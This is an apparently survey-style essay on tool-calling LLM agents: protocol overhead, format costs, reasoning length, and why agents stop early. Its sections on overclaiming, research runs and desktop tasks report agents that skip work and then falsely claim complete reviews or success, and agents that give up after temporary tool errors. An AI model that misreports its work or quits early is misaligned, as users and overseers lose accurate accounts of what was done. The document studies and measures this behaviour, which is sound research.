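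When a tool does something the model can't, the gain from using it can be many times larger than the loss from the function-calling protocol. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), twelve models solved 17 to 42% of deep permutation problems by reasoning alone and 76 to 94% with an exact solver. The solver itself made no mistakes, so the remaining failures came from formatting the request, parsing it or copying the result.

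### What the no-op condition measures

The 54-point figure for protocol overhead is the least reliable number in the experiment. The tool-using agent's prompt contains instructions to use the calculator for all arithmetic and "do NOT compute in your head". When the tool is a no-op, a model that follows these instructions has no permitted way to do arithmetic. Much of the accuracy that Qwen3-4B kept in this condition may have come from ignoring them.

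Removing the only permitted means of calculation and then restoring it would produce a large loss followed by a large gain even if the protocol itself had no effect on the score. This probably explains some of the 54.20 points lost and the 21.44 points gained. The total of −33.36 is more trustworthy because it doesn't involve the no-op condition, but it still compares two different prompts. The plain-reasoning prompt requires the model to write out its steps before the answer. The tool prompt asks for a final response that gives the answer first and then a brief explanation, which encourages the model less to work through the problem.

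A useless tool reply can also mislead a model. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on simple equations, giving them the output of a broken calculator that changed a digit, the size or the sign of the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 47 points below the best result without a tool, because models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it. Warning GPT-3.5 that the tool could make mistakes raised its accuracy from 46 to 81% when it reasoned step by step. A placeholder is less likely to mislead than a plausible wrong number, but a model that accepts tool output uncritically may still try to base its answer on it.

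The harm from empty or random tool results seems to depend on the model. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a test in which nine small models searched a codebase for the functions relevant to a reported issue. In some runs, the models had placebo tools that returned random output, which harmed two of the smallest models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 4 E2B. Eight of the nine did better with the real tools than with the placebo, so the information in the results mattered for most of them.

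Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, come closest to an independent test of the no-op result. They studied DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that answer questions about images by writing and running code. In one experiment, they let the agents make each call but replaced its result with an empty placeholder before the final answer. Across six reasoning benchmarks, this lowered DeepEyesV2's scores by 0.1 to 4.2 points, while Thyme's changes ranged from a 0.7-point loss to a 2.2-point gain. Neither agent's scores fell by anything close to 54 points, although both also made complete calls and got nothing back.

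The two agents had learned to use tools in training and could reason freely, which may account for the difference. Their results agree much better with the overlap finding. At least one of two tool-free versions also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved. On questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, the calls corrected 9.3% of answers and spoiled 9.4%, compared with the same agent when told not to use tools. For Thyme, the shares were 4.5% and 4.0%. The tools were mostly redundant in these agents but did little net harm.

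### Formats that leave no room to reason

A cleaner test of the protocol leaves out the tool result. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o-mini 100 competition-level mathematics problems and varied only how the model had to deliver its answer.

| How the model answered | Accuracy | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, step by step | 60% | 752 |
| Any valid JSON (a common format for structured data) | 51% | 436 |
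| JSON following a long, detailed template | 34% | 852 |
| A forced function call | 10% | 328 |

When the model had to respond with a function call, it wrote only the call's arguments and skipped the reasoning that normally came first. Accuracy fell by 50 points, even though there was no tool result to mislead the model. When the call was optional, GPT-4o-mini used it on 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o usually wrote out its reasoning and made the call in the same response, and also scored 57%, about the same as in free text. The function-calling format lowered accuracy by leaving out reasoning, so a harness that leaves room for reasoning before the call may avoid most of the loss.

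This fits the arithmetic experiment reasonably well. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues used to develop their gate, the agent had to begin with a tool call. If that requirement kept the agent from working through the problem first, it would probably have sent an incomplete calculation and accepted the result. This would look like under-computation, even though the cause came before the first call. Their results don't test this explanation directly.

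Format instructions can reduce performance even without a function call. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer reasoning questions in free text or in one of four structured formats. Qwen3-32B lost an average of 5.8 points when the prompt requested a format without enforcing it. This gives some independent support for the model's 12.84-point loss from style in the arithmetic experiment. Letting a model answer freely and then convert the answer in a second pass recovered most of the loss. Fan tried the same remedy on GPT-4o-mini and recovered 87% of the loss from the detailed template.

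### Newer models and larger tasks

Qwen3 and GPT-4.1-mini date from 2025, and two of the three models in the arithmetic experiment were small even then. Other groups do not appear to have repeated the four-condition chain with newer models, but studies of output formats suggest that the loss in performance has shrunk. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss, and sometimes a gain, when they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano for structured answers. Fan found no loss for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on competition problems, where it scored about 89% in every format.

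A model whose accuracy holds up on one test can still lose accuracy on another, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 88.7% to 52.5% with Fan's detailed template, largely because its answers ran into the token limit. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, a difference of seven answers out of 133. Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning, and that this lowers accuracy only on problems near the limit of a model's ability. If so, a stronger model will still lose accuracy, but on harder problems.

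For programming agents, the choice of tools seems to affect cost more than accuracy. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on software repair and self-contained computation tasks with three sets of tools: the usual set, a set restricted to shell commands for editing, and a single tool for running code. For each agent and task type, pass rates differed by less than three points between sets. The single tool cost between 24.6% less and 14.4% more than the cheaper of the other two sets, although the increase was not statistically significant.

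Yang and colleagues borrow the term "tool-use tax" from the arithmetic paper, but use it mainly to mean the overhead of including tool descriptions in the prompt. All their agents had tools, because they needed them to edit a codebase, so the comparison can't show how accurate the agents would have been without the protocol. It does show that working agents can switch between quite different tool formats with little effect on the outcome.

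### How long to reason before a call

If function calling suffers when the model has no room to reason, more room should help. *Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) tested this on 200 BFCL tasks that require a model to choose one of two to four functions and fill in its arguments. The program cut the model off after a fixed number of reasoning tokens and asked for the call.

| Limit on reasoning tokens | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-mini |
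|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 40.5% | 29.5% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 36.0% | 74.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 18.0% | 66.5% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 14.0% | 57.5% |

All three models did best with a limit of 32 reasoning tokens, about a sentence or two. A finer search on 100 of the tasks found a lower best limit for Qwen2.5-1.5B, between 8 and 16 tokens. Both Qwen models did worse with long reasoning than with none.

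Qwen2.5-1.5B's errors suggest why. Without reasoning, it chose the wrong function in 30.5% of tasks. Short reasoning cut this to 1.5%, apparently because the model named the right function early and then stuck to it. With 256 tokens of reasoning, it chose a wrong function in 28% of tasks and invented one in another 18%. In one weather task, it chose correctly after 32 tokens but called a nonexistent function, `photosynthesis.process`, after 256 tokens.

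Qi tested whether accuracy collapsed because the longer text pushed the formatting instructions too far from the call. Repeating the instructions just before the call raised accuracy at 32 tokens from 63% to 75% on a sample of 100 tasks, but at 256 tokens accuracy fell from 22% to 15%, so distance from the instructions can't explain the collapse.

The cut-off may still have contributed. At every limit, the Qwen models always ran out of tokens before they finished reasoning. Phi-3-mini stopped early in 68% of tasks at the 256-token limit, and its accuracy fell much less. Qi did not test models trained to reason at length, which determine when to stop. Lee and colleagues found that extended thinking before a structured answer recovered accuracy on mathematics and logic, so the best reasoning length probably depends on both the model and the task.

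Qi also tried to build a gate that would decide, for each task, whether Qwen2.5-1.5B should reason before its call. The signal was entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the available functions:

```
entropy = - sum over functions of p(function) * log p(function)
```

The entropy of the model's choice of function is zero if the model puts all its probability on one function, and about 0.69 nats if it splits the probability evenly between two. The gate allowed 32 tokens of reasoning when entropy was below a threshold and none when it was above.

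Compared with no reasoning, 32 tokens of reasoning corrected the answer on 60 tasks and made it wrong on 20. A perfect gate would have kept all 60 corrections and avoided the 20 losses, raising accuracy from 64% to 74%. But no entropy threshold beat always using 32 tokens. Average entropy was 0.51 on the tasks that reasoning helped and 0.63 on those it hurt, but the two groups overlapped widely and the difference could be chance (p = 0.092).

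The signal is limited to the choice of function, and a model can put high probability on one function but still need to work out the arguments. The entropy estimate was also crude because it used only the first token of each function's name, and in about a quarter of the tasks two or more names began with the same token. Using the full names produced a similar result (p = 0.071).

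## How often agents stop short

The arithmetic agents averaged fewer than two calls per question, so an agent that stopped early usually missed only one step. On a longer task, an agent can skip most of the work and still write a convincing final message, which may be all the user reads. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when an agent has to review a large set of files.

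### Files left unread

The OverclaimBench test has five scenarios, each ending with the agent writing a one-page brief. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a company's infrastructure settings (100 files) and a release check for payments software (221 files). The other two involve vetting 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's work from 519 documents.

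Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each scenario. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, which left 1,140 runs.

The agents left at least one file unread in 774 of these runs, or 67.9%. Claude Fable 5 did best, reading at least part of every file in 47 of its 100 runs. Grok-4.6 and GPT-5.6-terra did so in 18 runs each, and Gemini did so in none of its 40.

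A program computed these figures from the run transcripts, without a language-model judge. For each file, it listed the lines that appear in no other file of the scenario, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and spacing. A file counted as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in a tool result, including a search result. Listing a file's name or compiling it was not enough. Reading by subagents, helper agents that can do part of a main agent's work, also counted.

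This test is lenient because an agent gets credit for a whole file after reading one line of it. Agents read every distinctive line in only 19.3% of runs. In 17.8% of the runs where they read at least one line of every file, they read fewer than half of the lines.

The 774 runs ended prematurely only if the agents could have done more and the tasks required it. The agents could almost certainly have done more, since every run ended on its own and the largest scenario would have filled only 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models. It is less clear that the tasks required reading every file. An agent asked for a billing service's main risks might reasonably search for likely trouble spots instead. One of the 774 runs was a release check in which Claude Opus 5 read about 100 files in full, searched the rest for particular faults and explained this in its report.

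Smyth and colleagues also designed the scenarios to be demanding, mainly by trial and error with Claude Opus, and found that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% figure therefore shows that current agents often skip files in large reviews, but it is not an estimate for agent work in general.

### Reports that hide the gap

A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged how the agents reported the 774 incomplete reviews. For each one, it received the final message, any saved report and the list of unread files, and chose one of three verdicts.

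| Verdict | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit overclaim | 409 | 52.8% | Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of 240 proofs and claimed to have read them all in full |
| Omission | 213 | 27.5% | GPT-5.6-terra opened 136 of 221 files and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 |
| Admission | 152 | 19.6% | Claude Opus 5 opened 87 of 240 proofs and named 113 unread ones as the main gap |

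Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs and 54.6% of all runs. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in 54 runs and made a false claim in 8, while Claude Opus 5 made 36 false claims and never left the gap unmentioned.

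The judge assessed each case eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were between overclaim and omission, and these do not affect the 80.4% figure. The judge is consistent, but its verdicts could still be wrong.

To find out whether the skipped reading mattered, Smyth and colleagues had planted 15 defects in the files, such as a payment service that stores full card numbers. They checked every run for each defect in its scenario:

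| Type of run | Defects missed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 | 32.4% |
| Omission | 273 of 650 | 42.0% |
| Explicit overclaim | 720 of 1,237 | 58.2% |
| Admission | 367 of 478 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that touched every file. Unread evidence, rather than the false claim itself, raised the miss rate. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence, and only 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, although their users at least knew that the review was incomplete. Their miss rate was high partly because many of those runs were proof reviews, where the errors were hard to spot.

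More reading would not have caught every error. In some proof reviews, the agent read the faulty step, restated it in its correct form, and certified the proof. A gate that only checks for unread files would accept those reviews.

### What subagents changed

In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models on the same scenarios, requiring subagents in 600 runs and forbidding them in another 600.

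| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a file unread | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| All runs with a misleading report | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues emphasise the fourth row and conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. The last row, calculated from their counts for each model, is more encouraging. With subagents, users would have received 183 misleading reports instead of 276, because many more reviews were complete. The mix of models responsible for the incomplete reviews also changed. GPT-5.6-terra produced 64 of the 195 that remained, and every one of those reports was misleading.

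The prompt for the runs without subagents included an extra sentence instructing the agent to do all the work itself. Claude Opus 5 left files unread in 28 of these 100 runs, compared with 61 of 100 in the main experiment, where it didn't use subagents either. The three GPT models, which also worked alone both times, each left files unread in 7 to 17 fewer runs. The extra sentence may have made the agents more thorough, though a comparison across two experiments can't prove it.

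The main results leave out the clearest early stops in the data. Of the 200 first attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, eight (4%) ended without a review, most of them with a final message that work was still under way. Smyth and colleagues reran each of the eight once, received a review every time, and used the new runs in their analysis.

### Giving up during a research project

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted early stops on much longer tasks. They gave eight agents 100 research problems, most of them drawn from recent scientific papers. Each agent had to form a hypothesis, search for evidence, run experiments, analyse the results, write a report and review it, with no user to consult. The 800 runs averaged 92 steps.

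A judging agent read each run's logs, code and reports and matched the run's faults to a list of 45 failure patterns. It found premature termination in 129 runs (16.1%) and flagged it with reservations in another 108.

| Model | Harness | Premature terminations in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | Claude Code | 10 |
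| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 17 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Code | 23 |
| GPT-5 mini | Codex | 44 |

GPT-5 mini accounts for a third of the total, but it was the only model run in Codex, so the table cannot show whether the model or the harness was responsible. The six models run in Claude Code make a fairer comparison, and they still range from 6 to 23. Each agent tried each problem only once, under fixed limits on time and tokens. Fei and colleagues say pressure from those limits may have contributed.

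In one example of premature termination, a run by Qwen3.7-Max lasted four steps and about 65 seconds. The agent wrote a hypothesis, announced "Stopping. I've completed Stage A (Ideation)", and said it was ready for the next instruction. It had written no code and left the results file empty, although its instructions covered all six stages. The stop reason was an ordinary `end_turn`.

This run doesn't fit the pattern's definition, which describes an agent giving up at the first sign of trouble during execution, because nothing had gone wrong. The agent seems to have treated the end of a stage as the end of its turn, as it might in a conversation with a user. Telling it to continue would have had a good chance of working, since its instructions already included the remaining stages.

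Fei and colleagues classify some similar endings under other patterns, so the count of 129 may miss some runs that stopped too early in the sense used here. One example, classified as an environment interaction failure, is a run in which Qwen3.7-Max started a forecasting job in the background, said it would check the results and asked what the user would like next. No user was there, and the harness shut the job down. Another, classified as an engineering delivery failure, is a run in which Claude Sonnet 5 started training a model and ended its turn, relying on a scheduled wake-up to resume the session. The session closed before the wake-up, and the agent submitted no predictions.

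Far more often, in 660 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the report without fixing it. One agent compared a simple model for predicting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. In its review section, it wrote that the network was almost certainly broken and called the finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a basic comparison in a single line of code, but it left the claim in the abstract. Under the two-part definition, this is arguably a premature stop, because the agent knew what work remained and could have done it. The rate of premature stopping in these runs could therefore be anywhere from 16% to over 80%, depending on how much counts as required work.

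The judge adds further uncertainty. On 50 runs that human experts also labelled, its agreement with them was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure covers all 45 patterns together. Fei and colleagues are less confident about the group that includes premature termination, because judging it means deciding whether the agent's reasoning was adequate.

An earlier taxonomy of failures, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), already treated premature termination as its own category. It covers systems in which several agents work together on programming and mathematics. Cemri, Pan and colleagues organized the categories by phase of the agents' interaction and derived them from conversation records, without inspecting the files the agents produced. The share of failures in each category describes an older kind of system and does not measure how often a single agent in a tool-call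 loop stops early.

### Quitting after a tool error

Agents sometimes stop early after a temporary fault. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models on 47 tasks in simulated applications, such as a shop, a chat program and a stock-trading account. The models had over 300 tools to choose from, and some calls failed at random, as they might on an unreliable network. Some models treated a temporary error as final and politely explained why they could not finish instead of retrying. Li and colleagues call this "strategic defeatism" and found it especially prominent in OpenAI's model, which they identify as GPT-5 in some places and GPT-5.1 in others.

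Their averages per task give an indirect picture:

| Who did the task | Tasks solved | Successful calls | Failed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 19.1% | 2.55 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 14.9% | 3.94 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.8% | 9.12 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 10.23 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.5% | 18.70 | 13.01 |
| Human volunteers | 93.6% | 10.11 | 0.51 |

GPT-5.1 made about a quarter as many successful calls as the volunteers, who had the same tools and instructions. Many of its runs must have been too short to complete the task, so this is likely a case of under-computation. More calls did not guarantee success, though, since Llama 3.1 8B made nearly twice as many as the volunteers and solved the fewest tasks of any model in the table.

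Giving up after errors can explain only part of GPT-5.1's results. It averaged 0.33 failed calls per task, so at most a third of its runs included a failed call, yet 81% of all its runs failed. If the count of failed calls includes the simulated network faults, as its definition suggests, then at most about two-fifths of the failed runs included an error, and in the rest the model stopped or went wrong without one. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well recover better.

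### Claims of success on desktop tasks

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that operates a desktop computer through its graphical interface. The study used 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work in applications such as spreadsheets and browsers. The model, Qwen3.7-Plus, first checked whether a task was feasible, then made a plan and carried it out in up to 100 steps.

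The agent fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71. Of the failed runs, 64 (90%) ended with a claim of success, six ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped the last one. The agent had an explicit way to declare failure but never used it in roughly 9,100 model calls. In 61 of the 64 false claims, it mentioned no obstacle.

Not all of these 64 runs were premature stops. Failed runs were on average 2.4 times as long as successful ones, so the agent had often done a lot of work before making its claim. In one run, it noted in its reasoning that it had been "going in circles" and then declared the task done. In another, it reasoned that it should call the task infeasible but reported success instead. In both runs, the agent seems to have given up. In a document-editing task, however, it carried out its entire plan, which rested on wrong assumptions about the required style, so continuing with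 that plan would not have helped.

Kumar and colleagues also reran 70 of the failures with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, as the planner, and 23 succeeded. That suggests the tools and the step limit were adequate for at least some of the tasks. It does not show that the original agent could have finished them, and some of the reruns may have succeeded by luck.

CURA is an alarm that monitors a run from outside, using signals such as repeated doubts in the agent's reasoning, the amount of text it writes and unexpected changes on the screen. At a setting meant to keep false alarms below 10%, it flagged 42.3% of failed runs, typically 31 steps before the end, and 6.6% of successful ones. It worked best on long, unproductive runs. It caught only 22% of failures on browser tasks and none on document and media-player tasks, because those runs tended to end quickly with a confident false claim.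 The alarm therefore tends to miss short failed runs, where an early stop is most likely. Kumar and colleagues suggest a separate check when the agent claims to be done, which is where a gate would act.

### Why the figures cannot be pooled

Rates in everyday use can be very different from benchmark rates. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real programming sessions. That figure excludes milder cases, and many tasks in ordinary sessions are probably easier to finish than a review of 500 documents.

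| Data | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench | At least one file unread | 1,140 runs | 67.9% |
| OverclaimBench | Misleading report | 774 runs with a file unread | 80.4% |
| AutoResearch runs | Premature termination, according to a judge | 800 runs | 16.1% |
| OSWorld runs | Claim of success | 71 failed runs | 90% |
| Real programming sessions | Severe misrepresentation of success | 8,600 sessions | about 2% |

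Averaging these rates would be meaningless because they describe different events. The first and third rows cover work left undone, whatever the agent reported. The second and last cover false or misleading reports. An agent that stops after one stage and says so therefore belongs in the third row but not the second. The OSWorld row covers failures that ended with the agent claiming success, including some where it had finished its plan but got it wrong.

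How often agents appear to stop short depends just as much on the denominator. The 64 false claims of success on OSWorld are 90% of failed runs, 19% of all claims of success and 18% of all runs. The under-computation shares in the arithmetic experiment are percentages of wrong answers only.

Gate designers need a different figure, the share of all attempted stops that call for more work. On OSWorld, 267 of the agent's 331 claims of success were correct, so a gate that always sent the agent back would delay about four correct results for every incorrect one. In OverclaimBench, about two-thirds of the stops left a file unread, so the same gate would be justified far more often.

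## Why agents stop when they do

Researchers have proposed four causes of early stopping besides the protocol overhead and tool errors already described, though counts of early stops do not identify the cause. An agent's decision to stop may not follow its own judgment of the evidence. Its internal activations may hold information that its output does not use. Its training may have favoured short or plausible endings. A long context may prompt it to finish early.

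Experimenters tested the first two explanations by changing the agent or its harness and observing the effect on its decisions. Experiments also show that training can change how readily a model calls a tool, but the claim that length penalties make working agents quit early is mostly an inference. The evidence that long contexts make agents stop early consists largely of developers' reports and correlations.

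### Judging a result useless and searching on

The most detailed study of stopping concerns the opposite error, stopping too late. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents questions from HotpotQA and a search tool that the researchers could deliberately break. Each question had a knowledge base of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. The agent could take up to eight actions, each of which was a search, a keyword lookup or a final answer.

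When the source failed, the harness returned a paragraph from another question's knowledge base. Across six conditions, the source worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or began failing at the third result. An agent that always quit early or always kept searching would not do well in all of them.

To learn how an agent judged each result, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful or useless. In unaided runs, the agent never saw the answer. Every model whose judgments they recorded called a failing source's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Most models also called a paragraph with the needed facts useful 77 to 98% of the time, so they were not simply calling everything useless. Qwen2.5-7B recognised such paragraphs as useful only 57% of the time, and Search-R1, a search agent, called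 89% of real results useless.

The agents rarely acted on these judgments. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284, although it got 114 right when the harness forced it to answer at that point.

Poor estimates may partly explain why the agents kept searching. When asked for probabilities, Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, while Llama-3.1-8B underestimated the value of answering at once. But Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favoured answering.

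An agent that stops at a fixed step can look as if it responds to failures, because failures pile up over time. Zhang, Wan and colleagues therefore compared different histories at the same step:

```
contrast = P(answer | every result so far judged useless)
         - P(answer | latest result judged useless,
                      but an earlier one judged useful)
```

A positive contrast means that a run of useless results makes the agent more likely to answer. An agent scores zero if its stopping depends only on elapsed time or a deadline. When unaided, all four open-weight models scored below zero, so useless results made them less likely to answer. This can be sensible, since an agent that has found something useful has more to answer with. A second analysis separated out that effect, and each further useless judgment still lowered the three smaller models' chance of answering by one or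 two percentage points.

### Budgets, cues and a reasoning mode

Adding information to the prompt changed when the agents stopped, but it rarely made them base that decision on the evidence. The table shows this contrast for each condition.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
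| Permission and a stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Permission and a stated five-result rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Stated budget and a price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not run |
| Five-result rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

The budget prompt gave the number of actions left and warned that an unanswered question would count as wrong. On a failing source, the three smaller models then gave 51 to 79% of their answers on the last action. When the budget was doubled to 16 actions, the median answer moved to the sixteenth action, and the agents made about twice as many calls without getting more answers right.

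With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failing source, compared with 11% with it off. But when the source recovered after two failures, the model in reasoning mode answered too soon on 47% of questions, before it had seen any real results.

### Forcing an answer after five useless results

Once the agent has judged five results in a row useless, the enforced rule leaves finishing as its only available action. Any other judgment resets the count. The positive contrasts in the last row follow from this design, so the rule should be evaluated by whether the agents got more answers right.

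Under the rule, average success over the six conditions rose by 2.6 to 9.7 points for the four open-weight models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 40% to 51% on the source that always failed, but its average gain of 2.2 points could be chance. It was also the only unaided agent whose stops partly depended on the evidence. Doubling the budget did not change the action at which agents under the rule answered.

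The timing of the signal mattered, because a version that labeled results useless just as often, but at random, scored 1.1 to 2.9 points lower. A simple check for words shared between the question and the result worked about as well as the model's own judgment.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues devised the contrast after the first results were in, so they wrote down predictions for it and tested them on 300 new questions. All nineteen tests passed. Unaided contrasts were again negative, and the rule raised success by 3.0 to 6.1 points. On a fact-checking task the gain was 12.9 to 20.1 points, partly because a guess there is right half the time. The researchers recorded the predictions in their own document rather than with an outside registry. The failures were also simulated, and real tools often return partial or stale material that is harder to recognise as useless.

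### What carries over to stopping too early

The five-result rule does not carry over because it ends runs instead of extending them. It can even end them prematurely. When the source recovered only after five failures, the rule cut success by 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B.

The gap between judging and acting may well carry over. If a prompt cue or a deadline sets the stopping point, a stop is weak evidence that the work is done. In the same experiments, Qwen3-8B, when allowed to answer from memory, answered before getting any real result on 55% of the questions whose source recovered after three failures. Qwen2.5-7B's main failure was answering too early, even when unaided. The budget prompt raised its average success from 19.2% to 32.8%, a larger gain than the enforced rule produced.

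The study leaves open whether agents can tell that their own work is unfinished. Spotting an off-topic paragraph is easier than noticing that something is missing from a report, and Anthropic describes agents that confidently praise their own mediocre work. In the AutoResearch runs, however, agents often wrote down a serious flaw and delivered the report anyway, which looks like the same failure to act on a judgment. This explanation would be weaker if agents reliably kept working whenever they judged something missing.

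### Reading the need for a tool from hidden states

A model's activations may indicate that a task needs a tool even when the model then answers without one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* with a hidden-state probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. Their tasks ranged from 20 + 20 to trillion-scale arithmetic and questions about invented facts. They labeled a task as needing a tool for a given model if that model got it wrong when made to answer without tools.

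The probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The researchers trained it on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others. Its AUROC was 0.89 to 0.96 across six Qwen3 and Llama models. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random task that needs a tool than to a random task that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe still scored 0.83 to 0.96 within a single difficulty level, so it did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones.

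The models were much less selective. When told that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly, they lost an average of 6.3 points of accuracy on easy tasks and 11.1 on hard ones, even though they cut fewer calls on the hard tasks. An ordinary instruction to limit tool use can therefore cause under-computation.

Asking the model to reason first about whether it needed a tool could lower accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described the call it intended to make but never produced a valid one. In the usual loop, every such reply would end the run. The probe still predicted the need for a tool with an AUROC above 0.9.

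Sun, Liu and colleagues built Probe&Prefill to use this signal. If the probe's score is below a threshold, the harness starts the model's response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Otherwise, it starts with "I need to use a tool for this question". The model then writes the rest. This cut tool calls by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 points. The Llama models partly ignored the opening sentence, and controlling them required forcing the output format.

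The method has a large limitation for studying early stops, because it detects the need for a tool only before the first call. An agent that stops prematurely has often made several calls already, so the relevant question is whether any work remains, and a probe for that would need different labels. The existing probe also shows only that a classifier can extract the information. It does not show that the model's decision depends on that information, or that the model "knows" it and ignores it.

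### An activation pattern that controls the decision to call

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, came closer to the decision itself by changing activations and observing the output. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. Asked to "write" a function, Qwen3-8B called a tool, and asked to "discuss" it, the model replied in text. Averaging the difference over 300 pairs gave a vector:

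```
tool-call vector = average of (activation after an action verb
                               - activation after an analysis verb)
```

On held-out pairs, adding the vector turned every text reply into a tool call, and subtracting it turned every call into text. In the middle of longer customer-service runs with 16 to 43 tools, subtracting the same vector suppressed 36.7% of calls, and adding it produced calls on 70% of turns that had ended in text. A random vector of the same size changed the decision on at most 1.5% of turns.

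This is direct causal evidence about the choice that ends most tool-call loops. It also suggests that the wording of a request affects whether the model calls a tool. Instructions on how to format a call make one likely, with an average probability of 0.85 for a neutral request, but analysis verbs cut that to 0.004. A request to "look into" failing tests might therefore get a text reply, where a request to fix them would lead to tool calls, although this example goes beyond the verbs tested.

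Gong and colleagues measured whether a tool call began, but not whether the task needed it or whether it helped. Their vector can cause or prevent a stop, but that does not explain why an agent stops at the wrong moment.

### Rewards that favour short runs

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers often subtract something for length or for tool calls, to save money. *Not All Tokens Matter* gives a simple argument that a fixed penalty makes the model stop too soon. The 2025 paper writes the reward for an answer of length L as:

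```
reward(L) = accuracy(L) - λL
best length under this reward: slope of accuracy(L) = λ
```

If accuracy rises smoothly to a peak with diminishing gains, an extra call near the peak adds almost no accuracy. A penalty on length therefore makes the highest-reward run shorter and less accurate than the run at the peak. As an invented example, suppose an agent gets 66% of answers right with three calls, 69% with four and 70% with five, and the penalty subtracts two percentage points per call. The fourth call adds three points and the fifth adds only one, so training favours stopping after four calls, at 69% accuracy.

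The argument shows which way the incentive points, but it does not show that real agents follow it. Designers of training methods take seriously the risk that they do. *SlimSearcher* (2026) warns that a fixed penalty on tool calls induces "brevity bias", and *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may teach a model to avoid tools altogether.

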